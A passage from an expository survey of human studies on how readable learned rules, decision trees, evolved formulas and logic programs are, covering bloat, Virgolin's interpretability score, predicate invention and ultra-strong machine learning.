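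A bigger difficulty for this question is that Feldman's participants had to find a rule from examples and never read a formula, whereas the reader of a learned program already has the rule and must apply or explain it. A concept could be hard to discover but easy to use once someone has written it down.

### What slows people down when they read rules

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested people who did have the rules in front of them. They used decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules, to describe either the food preferences or the medical treatment of fictional aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to choose a food or drug that fitted the rules, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion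 was right.

The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand to vary one kind of complexity at a time. Some sets differed in the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). Others differed in how many times the facts about the alien appeared in the rules. A third group introduced one, three or five new concepts, each a combination of conditions. They either named each concept and defined it on a separate line, or wrote out the combination inside the rules.

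The table shows how much time each change added to a correct answer, on average.

| Change to the rules | Food rules | Medical rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts separately instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the alien's facts | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

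New concepts slowed readers the most. At these rates, going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten adds only eight or nine. The effects of lines and output terms were statistically significant in only one of the two subject areas, and the effect of repetition was not significant in either.

New concepts may slow people down partly because introducing them adds text. But length can't explain why people were slower when the concepts had names, because naming them made the rules themselves shorter. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help. They suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. Logic-learning systems that invent predicates produce programs with a similar layout, though they may reuse each predicate more often than these rules reused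 a concept.

None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer, as the pooled experiments on Java code also suggested. More than half of the 900 people recruited failed the practice questions or were excluded from the analysis for other reasons, so the times come only from people who could already handle such rules.

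Other researchers did find that people make more mistakes with larger models. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reviews two such studies. In 2011, Huysmans and co-authors tested decision tables, decision trees and rules, and found that people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence as the models grew, though the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. They proposed that beyond a certain complexity a model stops being useful in practice. In 2016, Piltaver and co-authors varied the structure of decision trees and timed people on tasks such as classifying a case and explaining a classification. They found a clear relationship between complexity and interpretability.

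### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim argue that researchers often confuse a rule's comprehensibility, which is how accurately people apply it to new cases, with its plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept it. For example, people can easily apply a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but anyone who knows about the weather would reject it.

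They expected that longer rules might often be more plausible, and tested this on pairs of learned rules about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, films, and the quality of life in cities. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that covered the same or a similar number of examples. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its odour alone, while the long rule used four conditions on its gills, stalk, ring and spores. Crowd workers made 1,002 judgements about which rule in a pair was more plausible.

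The table gives Kendall's τ between the difference in rule length and people's preference. A positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule. The last column comes from a second experiment, for which the researchers reported τ only on the two topics where length made a difference.

| Topic | First experiment | After testing the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
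| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | not reported |
| Films | −0.01 | not reported |

In the first experiment, people preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and had no significant preference between longer and shorter rules about traffic and films.

The second experiment tested whether people had misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting two groups, but a rule with "and" covers only the cases that meet both conditions. A reader who takes "and" in the first sense will think each added condition widens the rule, when it actually narrows it. The researchers added entry questions that people could answer correctly only if they understood "and" in the logical sense. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

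With the new questions, the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Many participants in the first experiment therefore probably judged the plausibility of rules they would have applied wrongly.

Preferring longer rules can be reasonable, because a rule with more conditions covers fewer cases but may be right about a larger share of them. When Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how the film rules had performed, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher share of correct predictions (τ = 0.24). They paid little attention to how many films each rule covered, even though a success rate based on a handful of films is much less reliable than one based on many.

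People who know the subject may want more than the shortest rule that works. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred a model that listed the evidence from every attribute for and against a diagnosis. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students compared models learned from two data sets. The students found larger models more understandable for data on labour, which they were expected to know well, but preferred smaller ones for data on contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about.

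These findings are consistent with the studies in which larger models slowed people down or led them into errors, because nobody in this case had to work out what a rule predicts. A doctor who rejects a one-line rule may understand it perfectly but still want to know whether it fits with everything else about the patient. For the same reason, a high plausibility rating is poor evidence that someone has understood a program. People may even check a detailed program less carefully than a bare one because it seems more plausible.

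### Text length or steps?

Most of these studies measure the size of the model as written, not the computation behind each prediction, which Lipton treated separately. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) instead counted the operations a model carries out on a particular input. In their example, the same decision tree takes 17 operations for an input that reaches its answer after five branches and 32 for one that reaches its answer after ten.

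In one study, researchers asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For this model and the neural network, participants filled in a worksheet with every multiplication and addition, while for the tree they followed a diagram. Each participant first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then had to give the answer for a slightly different input without new blanks for redoing the calculation.

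| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Researchers routinely call decision trees interpretable, and participants did best with them, but more than a third got at least one of the two tree questions wrong. On the changed input for the neural network, participants did not do significantly better than chance. Some spent more than half an hour on a network, so a network might not count as simulatable even when they answered correctly.

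People took longer when there were more operations, for all three kinds of model. Their accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but only for the trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that the range of operation counts may have been too narrow for the other models, or that some participants never understood the task.

Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, so the researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations. They caution that no other kind of model in the study took a similar number, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something else about neural networks. The result therefore doesn't establish 100 operations as a general limit on what people can follow, or show that they can follow a tree with 90.

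The results for trees don't fully separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text either. The researchers trained four trees on different data, and larger trees tend to have longer paths, so accuracy may fall on longer paths partly because people are looking at a bigger, more cluttered diagram. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving people short and long paths through the same tree, and then paths of equal length through trees of different sizes.

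The amoebas show how much the two measures can differ. The species "round and light, or angular and small" can be written as two rules with four conditions in all. It can also be written as a tree that first tests shape, then shading if the amoeba is round or size if it is angular, or as a table with a row for each of the eight possible amoebas. The table has far more text than the rules, with 24 entries for the features alone. But to classify one amoeba, a reader makes two or three checks with the rules and two with the tree, or matches three features in the table. The reader has to search for the right row, but doesn't have to read all 24 entries closely.

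The experiments offer some support for counting what a person has to process. In the "hurricane check" program from the brain-scanner study, readers could skip the remaining conditions once one applied. In the study of alien rules, an extra line added only about a second. The researchers had noticed that people could quickly scan the conditions for relevant terms, so participants may have skipped most of the lines that didn't concern the alien. A new concept took longer because they had to work out whether it applied.

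A rule's text can also leave out steps that the reader has to work through. In a rule list, unlike a decision set, each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. To know when the fifth rule applies, a reader has to work out when the first four don't, although the fifth doesn't mention them. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described when a model would give a particular answer faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists.

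Counting steps has its own weakness, because some steps are much harder than others. A comparison and a multiplication both count as one operation, but most people find it easier to see that −80 is less than −64 than to multiply −218 by 0.2. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from Randall Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions are short and require only a couple of checks at each turn, but the driver has to work out whether a number is prime and know the names of the presidents.

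The right measure also depends on what the reader wants to know. If they want the output for one input, the evidence favours the number of steps, weighted by difficulty, over the length of the text. But a reader who wants to know every kind of case that a tree accepts has to follow all its branches, so the size of the whole tree matters. A limit on depth is most useful to someone checking a single decision, such as a defence lawyer verifying a client's risk score. A regulator who has to approve the whole tree would also need a limit on the number of branches.

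## What makes a learned formula hard to read besides its length?

People mostly compare values when they apply a rule or follow a decision tree, but reading a formula also requires calculation, and few people can work out the cosine of 2.3 in their heads. Two formulas of the same length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. Even so, researchers in symbolic regression have worked mainly on length, partly because genetic programming tends to produce formulas far longer than necessary.

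### Why evolved formulas grow

Genetic programming makes new formulas mainly by crossover, which replaces a random branch of one formula's tree with a random branch of another's. The trees usually grow over many generations, even after their accuracy stops improving. Much of this growth is bloat, such as adding 0 or multiplying by 1.

*GP & Bloat*, a set of lecture slides, gives several reasons for this growth. For any given behaviour, there are many more long programs than short ones, so a random search finds long ones more often. Crossover also produces many tiny trees that are too simple to do well, and selection removes them, which raises the average size of those that remain.

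Terence Soule tested another explanation for program growth in his dissertation, using problems from three fields. Crossover usually damages a program, but if most of a tree has no effect, the change will probably land somewhere harmless. Programs with more useless code therefore tend to have offspring that work as well as they do. Soule found that this causes some of the growth but not all. He attributed the rest to "removal bias", which arises because the branch that crossover removes has to be small to be harmless, while the branch it inserts can be any size.

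The bluntest way to stop the growth is to cap the depth of the trees. A gentler way is parsimony pressure, which makes a program pay for its size. The documentation of ECJ, a software library for evolutionary computation, gives the simplest version as

F = A × R + S,

where S is the program's size and R is its ordinary score, such as its error. If R is an error, a lower F is better, and the designer's choice of A decides how much accuracy is worth. Suppose one formula has 5 nodes and an error of 0.20, and another has 11 nodes and an error of 0.10. With A = 100 they score 25 and 21, so the longer one wins. With A = 50 they score 15 and 16, so the shorter one wins.

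Designers often have no good reason to prefer one value of A, so many systems treat error and size as separate objectives. They return every formula except those that another formula beats on one objective and at least matches on the other. Both formulas above would be on this trade-off front, but a formula with 14 nodes and an error of 0.15 would not, because the 11-node formula is both shorter and more accurate. The user then has to choose from the front, and *rEGGression* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring such results, notes that looking through hundreds of different expressions isn't easy.

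### A formula that nobody expected

In an early experiment, John Koza gave genetic programming 20 values of cos 2x, with x between 0 and 2π. The formulas could use arithmetic and sine but not cosine. A mathematician might have expected the textbook identity 1 − 2 sin² x. One run instead produced

sin(2 − 2x − sin(sin(sin(sin(sin(sin((sin(sin 1))²))))))).

The long chain of sines doesn't contain x, so it is a constant, about 0.433. Subtracting it from 2 gives 1.567, which is close to π/2, or 1.571. So the formula is almost the same as sin(π/2 − 2x), which equals cos 2x, and its error is never more than 0.004. *On Comprehension of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Slivnik, Kovačević and colleagues, 2022) reports that Koza called the solution mysterious and used Mathematica to check that it fitted the curve. *Trigonometric Identities* reports that a related method, grammatical evolution, also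 approximated π/2 by applying sine to 1 repeatedly.

The sines build a constant that the search had no direct way to write. Although they look like bloat, they strictly aren't, because the output would change without them. With the square written as a product, the formula has 20 nodes, and 13 of them serve only to make 0.433. Anyone with a calculator can work out that number and simplify the formula to sin(1.567 − 2x), which has six nodes. But it still takes mathematical knowledge to notice that 1.567 is nearly π/2 and remember the identity.

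### A score based on people's answers

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Marco Virgolin and co-authors tried to find out which features make a formula hard to read. They generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, whole numbers, multiples of π, arithmetic, powers, roots, sine and cosine. They then advertised an online quiz to university departments, on Twitter and on a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. Each person answered four questions on simulatability and four on decomposability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

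One simulatability question was to find the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The top is 41 and the bottom is cos 3.14, or about −1, so the answer is about −41. One decomposability question was how 5 √sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. For positive x the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the formula is bounded but not always defined.

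The researchers received 2,672 answers from 334 people. They described each formula by four counts: its size in nodes, its operations, its non-arithmetic operations (such as sine), and the places where one non-arithmetic operation directly encloses another. They pooled the answers for formulas with identical counts and dropped any pool with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 samples. For each sample they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted a linear model to the result as a percentage:

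score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations.

The first two formulas below have seven nodes each, but their scores are 12 points apart. The other three are versions of Koza's problem.

| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y)(z + w) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.2 |
| sin(cos(x + yz)) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 64.4 |
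| cos(2x) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73.9 |
| sin(1.567 − 2x) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 73.0 |
| Koza's evolved formula | 20 | 15 | 11 | 7 | −1.3 |

Adding a variable to a sum lowers a formula's score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and an operation. Putting a sine around a formula lowers the score by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the formula already has a sine or cosine on the outside. One nested sine therefore lowers the score as much as nine or ten extra terms.

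The score of −1.3 is impossible, since neither correctness nor confidence can be negative. The survey formulas were at most four levels deep, and the linear model fails on one as deep as Koza's. The model also gives almost equal scores to cos(2x) and sin(1.567 − 2x), although a reader recognizes the first at once and has to work out the second.

The model also explains only about half of the variation among the samples (R² was 0.51 on the training data and 0.55 in cross-validation). Its average error was 26%, so a gap of 12 points between two particular formulas could easily be misleading.

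The separate coefficients are even less certain, because the four counts rise together. Adding a sine increases the size, the number of operations and the number of non-arithmetic operations. In a formula that uses only arithmetic on pairs of terms, the size is one more than twice the number of operations, so we can't tell from such formulas which of the two matters. The small coefficient for size therefore doesn't prove that size has little effect, because the other coefficients may include some of that effect.

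Virgolin and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of question, so a high score could reflect good tracing, good reasoning about a formula's behaviour, or both. Random formulas are limited too, because they have no subject matter. A physicist recognises mv²/2 as kinetic energy without calculating anything, and counting nodes or sines can't measure that familiarity.

### Searching for a high score instead of a small size

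The researchers then used the score to guide a search. They compared two versions of the same genetic programming system, one that minimised error and size and one that minimised error and maximised the score. They ran each version 50 times on 13 data sets, five artificial and eight real.

At the accurate end of the trade-off front, the version with the score had significantly lower error on the training data for all but one of the 13 data sets, and on new data for nine of them. Its formulas were often longer but contained fewer sines, logarithms and similar functions. On the Boston housing data, for example, its accurate formulas typically had nine nodes and lost 4.7 points for complexity, while those from the version that minimised size typically had four nodes and lost 7.4 points. The way nodes are counted may explain this. Applying a sine adds one node to a formula, while an addition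 adds at least two, the operator and another term. Minimising size therefore favours the operations that people found hardest.

Virgolin and colleagues think the gain in accuracy came from a greater variety of formulas. Since the score depends on four counts, more formulas can survive without one beating another, and the search is less likely to get stuck. The gain doesn't mean that readable formulas are more accurate. They judged the resulting formulas to be at least as easy to interpret as those from the other version, but did not show them to new readers.

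Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming*, widened the comparison to eight measures. They optimised each one alongside error on six public data sets, with 30 runs per setting. Three measures described the tree in general terms. These were its size, its depth and its visitation length, which adds every node's distance from the root to the size and so penalises deep nesting. A fourth counted the different input variables in a formula. The other four were Virgolin's score and its three components besides size, which count operations, non-arithmetic operations and nested non-arithmetic operations.

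Penalising only non-arithmetic or nested operations produced formulas too big for the researchers to analyse, presumably because ordinary arithmetic could still grow unchecked. Only two measures, the number of operations and the visitation length, kept the best formula below 20 nodes on every data set. Some searches simplified too much. On the data about heating buildings, the search that used Virgolin's score ended with a formula that contained no input variables. That formula is a constant, so it is easy to follow but can't tell one building from another.

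The most successful setting treated the four components of Virgolin's score as separate objectives. On four of the six data sets, it produced the formula the researchers judged most interpretable, or one of the two best. They could not tell whether keeping the objectives separate had helped or whether the weights in the score were wrong. The researchers made these judgements themselves, favouring formulas that were small, free of trigonometry, reasonably accurate and based on relevant variables. The ranking therefore reflects their preferences as much as how well people understand the formulas.

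### Recent work, mostly without readers

Newer studies of symbolic regression often rely on size or the researchers' own impressions to judge readability, too. *GESR* (2026) compares how compact and interpretable different systems' formulas are by counting their nodes. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) argues that its formulas are small enough to "stand a chance of being interpretable", but doesn't try to interpret them. In *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA* (2025), the researchers themselves examined how the weather affected part of one randomly chosen formula about bicycle hire.

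*Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) came closer to testing understanding, but used language models instead of people. One copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B, described a formula in words, and another copy tried to recover the formula from the description alone. If the recovered formula gave different results, the first copy wrote a more detailed description, moving through five levels from one sentence about the overall trend to an account of every term. The process succeeded in 84% of 250 runs.

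Among formulas of 3 to 17 nodes, longer ones needed more detailed descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.28. On four of the five data sets, the level of detail varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas. The result may therefore reflect the model's reliability more than the formulas. Mayrhuber and colleagues call for a study with people.

One of their examples shows how a short formula can be easy to explain and still leave out what an expert would want to know. They generated data from

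√(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²),

and the search always returned x₁x₂. This has three nodes and explains 99.7% of the variation, and the second copy recovered it from a description every time. But two of the four variables have vanished, along with the square root that showed how the parts fit together.

### Bloat or an unfamiliar design?

Slivnik and colleagues gave people evolved programs in the form of attribute grammars, which define a small language with rules for its sentences and equations that compute what each sentence means. In one of these languages, commands such as "right" and "up" move a robot around a grid, and the grammar has to compute the robot's final position.

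The hand-written grammar passes the current position from one command to the next. For "right, up, left, down" the robot goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0). The evolved grammar instead gives each command its own displacement, with x and y swapped, and combines the displacements at the end. "Right" has the displacement (0, −1). A later equation subtracts the −1, giving +1, and the last step moves it back to x. The result is always correct, but a reader who looks up "right" and finds (0, −1) will probably think it is a mistake.

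The participants were computer science students at two Slovenian universities. In a first test on attribute grammars in general, 16 students from Ljubljana averaged 72% and 33 from Maribor averaged 52%. The researchers then gave the evolved grammars to the stronger group, so that a poor result couldn't be blamed on weaker students. The 26 Maribor students who stayed for the second test got the hand-written grammars, and neither group could run any code.

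| Task | Hand-written grammars | Evolved grammars |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct grammar: equal numbers of a, b and c | 92% | 38% |
| Choose the correct grammar: arithmetic expressions | 65% | 25% |
| Choose the correct grammar: robot | 77% | 0% |
| Choose the correct grammar: "where" statement | 69% | 88% |
| Repair an equation: equal numbers of a, b and c | 85% | 81% |
| Repair an equation: arithmetic expressions | 73% | 44% |
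| Repair an equation: robot | 81% | 88% |
| Average | 77% | 52% |

The stronger group did much worse overall. For the "where" statement, however, the evolved grammar happened to be identical to the hand-written one, and the Ljubljana students did better, as they had in the first test. The difference on the other tasks is therefore probably due to the grammars. Students also repaired the robot grammar, although none of them could pick out the correct one earlier. The fault was in the robot's starting position, so they could correct it without understanding the rest.

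Unlike the hand-written grammars, the evolved ones contained some bloat, and several had an unfamiliar design. To separate the effects of these two differences, the same team ran a second experiment, reported in *The Impact of Code Bloat on Genetic Program Comprehension* (Kosar, Kovačević and colleagues, 2023). They manually added bloat to the hand-written grammars, for instance by replacing 0 with 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 − 1, and gave the same seven tasks to 46 new students from both universities.

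| Grammars | Students | Operands and operators | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 26 | 341 | 77% | 41 minutes |
| Evolved | 16 | 401 | 52% | 56 minutes |
| Hand-written with added bloat | 46 | 869 | 47% | 54 minutes |

Bloat (useless length) alone made the grammars much harder to understand. But the evolved grammars were only 18% longer than the hand-written ones, and students did about as badly on them as on grammars two and a half times as long, so length can't explain their difficulty. The difference was clearest for the robot grammar, where nearly 40% of students identified the correct version when it was bloated and none did when its design was unfamiliar.

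Kosar and colleagues conclude that bloat and unexpected solutions contribute equally to the difficulty. Their data don't support such an exact claim, because the result depends on how much bloat they added and how strange the evolved designs happened to be. They also compared students from different years without repeating the first test, and bloat added by hand may differ from bloat that evolves.

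The students' opinions did not match their results. On a five-point scale of simplicity, students with hand-written grammars rated them 3.4 on average, and those with evolved grammars rated them 2.7. Students with bloated grammars got more than half the answers wrong, yet rated the grammars about as simple as the first group had rated the clean ones. Perhaps readers don't notice their many small slips because each bloated equation looks like routine arithmetic.

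The two problems also need different fixes. Ordinary algebra software can reduce 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 to 0, and could remove most of the added bloat before anyone reads the formula. But it would not turn the robot's swapped displacements back into a position that changes from one command to the next.

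## Does a program become clearer when its repeated parts are named?

Algebra software can delete code that has no effect, but not repeated code that the program needs. Programmers usually move repeated lines into a named function and call that instead. Some learning systems do something similar. In logic programming, a learner can define an auxiliary relation of its own, called an invented predicate, which can make a program much shorter. But the learner can't name the relation for its meaning, so it uses a name like `p1`.

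### Great-grandparent in 96 symbols or 24

Suppose a learner knows only who is whose father and who is whose mother, and has to define "great-grandparent". Each of the three steps down the family tree can go through a father or a mother, so the definition takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Two of them are

```
p(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,D), father(D,B).
p(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,D), mother(D,B).
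```

and the other six work through the remaining combinations. If the learner invents a relation that covers both fathers and mothers, three rules are enough:

```
p(A,B) :- p1(A,C), p1(C,D), p1(D,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

Textual complexity counts every occurrence of a relation name or variable. Each of the eight long rules has four names and eight variables, so the first program's size is 96. The second program's size is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24. The gap widens with each generation, and for great-great-grandparents the sizes are 240 and 27.

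Inventing a relation doesn't always make a program shorter. "Grandfather" takes 18 symbols without `p1` and 21 with it. Cropper and Dumančić describe how the ILP system Metagol fills in rule templates, one of which allows only two conditions. This limit is the only reason Metagol invents a relation, `inv1`, to drop the first four elements of a list. It can't put four `tail` conditions in one rule, so `inv1` drops two elements and the program uses it twice. The program has 18 symbols, whereas a single rule with four conditions would have 15.

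### How students read the two versions

Muggleton and co-authors expected people to understand a program better if an invented relation made it shorter. They tested this on 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had all taken at least one Prolog course. The fullest account of the programs and scores is in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues.

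Each student read definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, each named `p`. Two of the four used the invented relation. Some students saw the familiar names `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`, with two-letter strings in place of people's names. For each program, students answered seven questions about which people `p` applied to. They also had to give `p` a meaningful name, either before or after the questions. The program was shown again alongside the questions, although the team's definition of comprehensibility requires students to answer without still seeing it.

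The researchers expected the largest benefit for great-grandparent, where the invented relation cuts the program's size by three quarters. The relation raised scores by about 1.6 points out of 7, but only among students who saw unfamiliar names and named the program after answering. Even for them, the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). This may be partly because most students did well on great-grandparent anyway, which left little room for improvement.

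The table shows how scores varied between programs. The overall averages combine Schmid and colleagues' figures for students who gave a correct name, a wrong name or no name.

| Program | Size without and with `p1` | Average score out of 7 | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 and 21 | 5.68 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
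| Grandparent | 36 and 21 | 5.91 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 and 24 | 6.24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 and 27 | 4.16 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students did best on the program that is by far the longest without `p1`, and worst on ancestor, which is short in both versions. With the invented relation, the main part of ancestor is

```
p(A,B) :- p1(A,B).
p(A,B) :- p1(A,C), p(C,B).
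```

The second rule uses `p` to define `p`, so a reader has to see that two rules cover chains of any length. Wrong names for `p` were typically too general, such as "related". But everyone read the programs in the same order, so practice may have made great-grandparent easier, and tiredness may have made ancestor harder.

Students who named a program correctly scored higher on all four. Students who are good at Prolog would probably do better at both naming programs and answering questions about them, so the higher scores don't show that recognising a relation makes it easier to use. Having to think of a name before answering the questions didn't generally raise scores.

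Familiar names seemed to help. Average scores were higher with `father` and `mother` than with `q1` and `q2` on all four programs, although the difference was significant only for grandfather (1.55 points, p = 0.03). Replacing `father` with `q1` leaves the symbol count unchanged, so program size does not explain this difference. The difference may be larger here than elsewhere, because anyone who sees `father` can draw on what they know about families. Readers would have less knowledge to draw on with a program that defines a new scientific concept.

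More experienced readers may not need the help. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly, and most could name the programs whichever version they saw. Some wrote their own names for `p` and `p1` on the sheet before they answered.

Size counts don't reflect the choice of names in ordinary code either. Wang and Barr's readability model measures how unexpected the names are, but it also uses many other features, so its success doesn't show how much names contribute.

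### Learning a rule by reading it

The team's second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion, that a learned program should teach people more than the examples it was learned from. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fictional chemistry problem and gave it to 43 students who knew Prolog.

Of the 22 students who first tried to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. They then read the rules that Metagol had learned from the same examples and averaged 5.24 on a matching set of questions. Another 21 students read the rules without first looking for them and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

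The rise from 1.76 probably overstates how much students learned from the rules. Five of the questions had two possible answers and two had four, so someone who guessed every time would average 3. Students could also choose "don't know", and many presumably did so before they saw the rules. A score of 4.33 is modest compared with guessing. The students had studied Prolog but still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, which is evidence against the claim that people can easily read logic programs.

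The experiment shows that people can use a rule they couldn't find for themselves. Everyone read the same four rules, so it didn't test whether a shorter version would have taught them more.

### When a learned program does harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) asked whether a correct learned program could leave people worse off than studying examples alone. They defined its effect as

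accuracy after an explanation of the program − accuracy after self-study,

so a negative value means that the explanation did harm.

Researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources, so that people couldn't rely on experience. An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks on a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one. To win in three, the player makes a single pair that the opponent has to block, chosen so that the player can win in two moves after the block.

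Participants read these rules as sentences and pictures beside example positions, not as Prolog. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online with middling initial scores. Half saw explanations, and half learned only which moves were right. The explanations had no clear effect on one-move wins, improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and worsened it on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

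Ai and colleagues explain this with two limits, which together they call a cognitive window. The first is on how large a set of possible programs people can search through as they learn:

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

Here m is the number of rule templates, p the number of basic relations, j the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of rules that everyone in the group can grasp. In this game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. The researchers estimated n as two for the online participants and four for a group of students, which gives limits of 1,024 and about a million possibilities. The three-move strategy needs seven rules, or about 34 billion possibilities, which is above both limits. They expect a program above the limit to do harm, because people learn only part of it.

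The second limit is on the work of applying a program, measured as the total size of everything the program handles while it runs on a given case. A nine-square board, for example, counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square. A program can help only if applying it takes less work than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. The learned rule for one-move wins is to find a move that wins, which people would do anyway. The rule for two-move wins lets a player count pairs instead of checking every reply the opponent could make.

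On this account, both the length of the text and the number of steps matter. But Ai and colleagues estimated n from how much of the strategy the same participants could put into words, so the fit between the limits and the results isn't an independent test. Three-move wins are also harder than two-move wins for reasons other than the length of the rules. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect.

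The idea of a pair came from the researchers, not the learner, and they explained it to both groups before training. That may be why it helped, whereas the newly defined concepts in Lage and colleagues' alien rules slowed readers down. A new concept takes effort to learn, so it saves a reader effort overall only if they use it often enough.

### Explanations written by language models

In the island game, people had translated the learned program into readable sentences by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate this step in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). Their ILP system learned to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the remaining suspect gates most evenly. Language models then translated the programs into plain English. Three models, including two that had written explanations, rated the new explanations higher than the handmade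 templates from earlier studies, even though those templates had helped people learn.

The researchers then divided 144 people into three groups. One received the language models' explanations, one received short explanations by experts, and one received neither. All three groups took tests on circuits, on a similar problem with water pipes, and on finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the tests.

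Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than either other group. The experts had kept to the central rule, while the language models wrote more. This could mean that brevity helps, but the researchers found the pattern only after splitting up the participants, and the explanations differed in more than length. The models also date from early 2025, so newer ones might do better. The study shows more clearly that a high score from a language-model judge didn't mean people would learn more.

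### One library for many programs

An invented relation can pay for itself within one program. Library learning spreads the cost over many programs by turning the code they share into reusable functions. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that alternates between solving tasks and looking for common parts in its solutions. It looks for the library L that minimises

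length of L + total length of the solutions when rewritten with L.

This is minimum description length again, with a whole collection of programs in place of the data.

One of DreamCoder's tasks was to sort a list of numbers. A typical solution takes five function calls using the learned library, or 32 when written with only the functions the system started with. The short version finds the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It uses a learned function for the nth largest number, which is built from other learned functions, including one for the maximum.

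A reader who knows what that function does can ignore everything beneath it, but checking it means following the definitions down through four layers. Tracing the whole program by hand also takes just as many steps as before, because each call still runs all the code below it. Counting only the five calls leaves out this work.

Ellis and colleagues describe such layered code as naturally interpretable. But Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) note in *LILO* that DreamCoder's libraries can be hard to decipher unless the reader knows both the subject and lambda calculus, the notation DreamCoder uses to write functions.

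A function can also shorten a collection of programs without standing for any idea a person would recognise. In *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) introduce Stitch, a faster tool for finding shared code. Their small example has three programs that contain these formulas:

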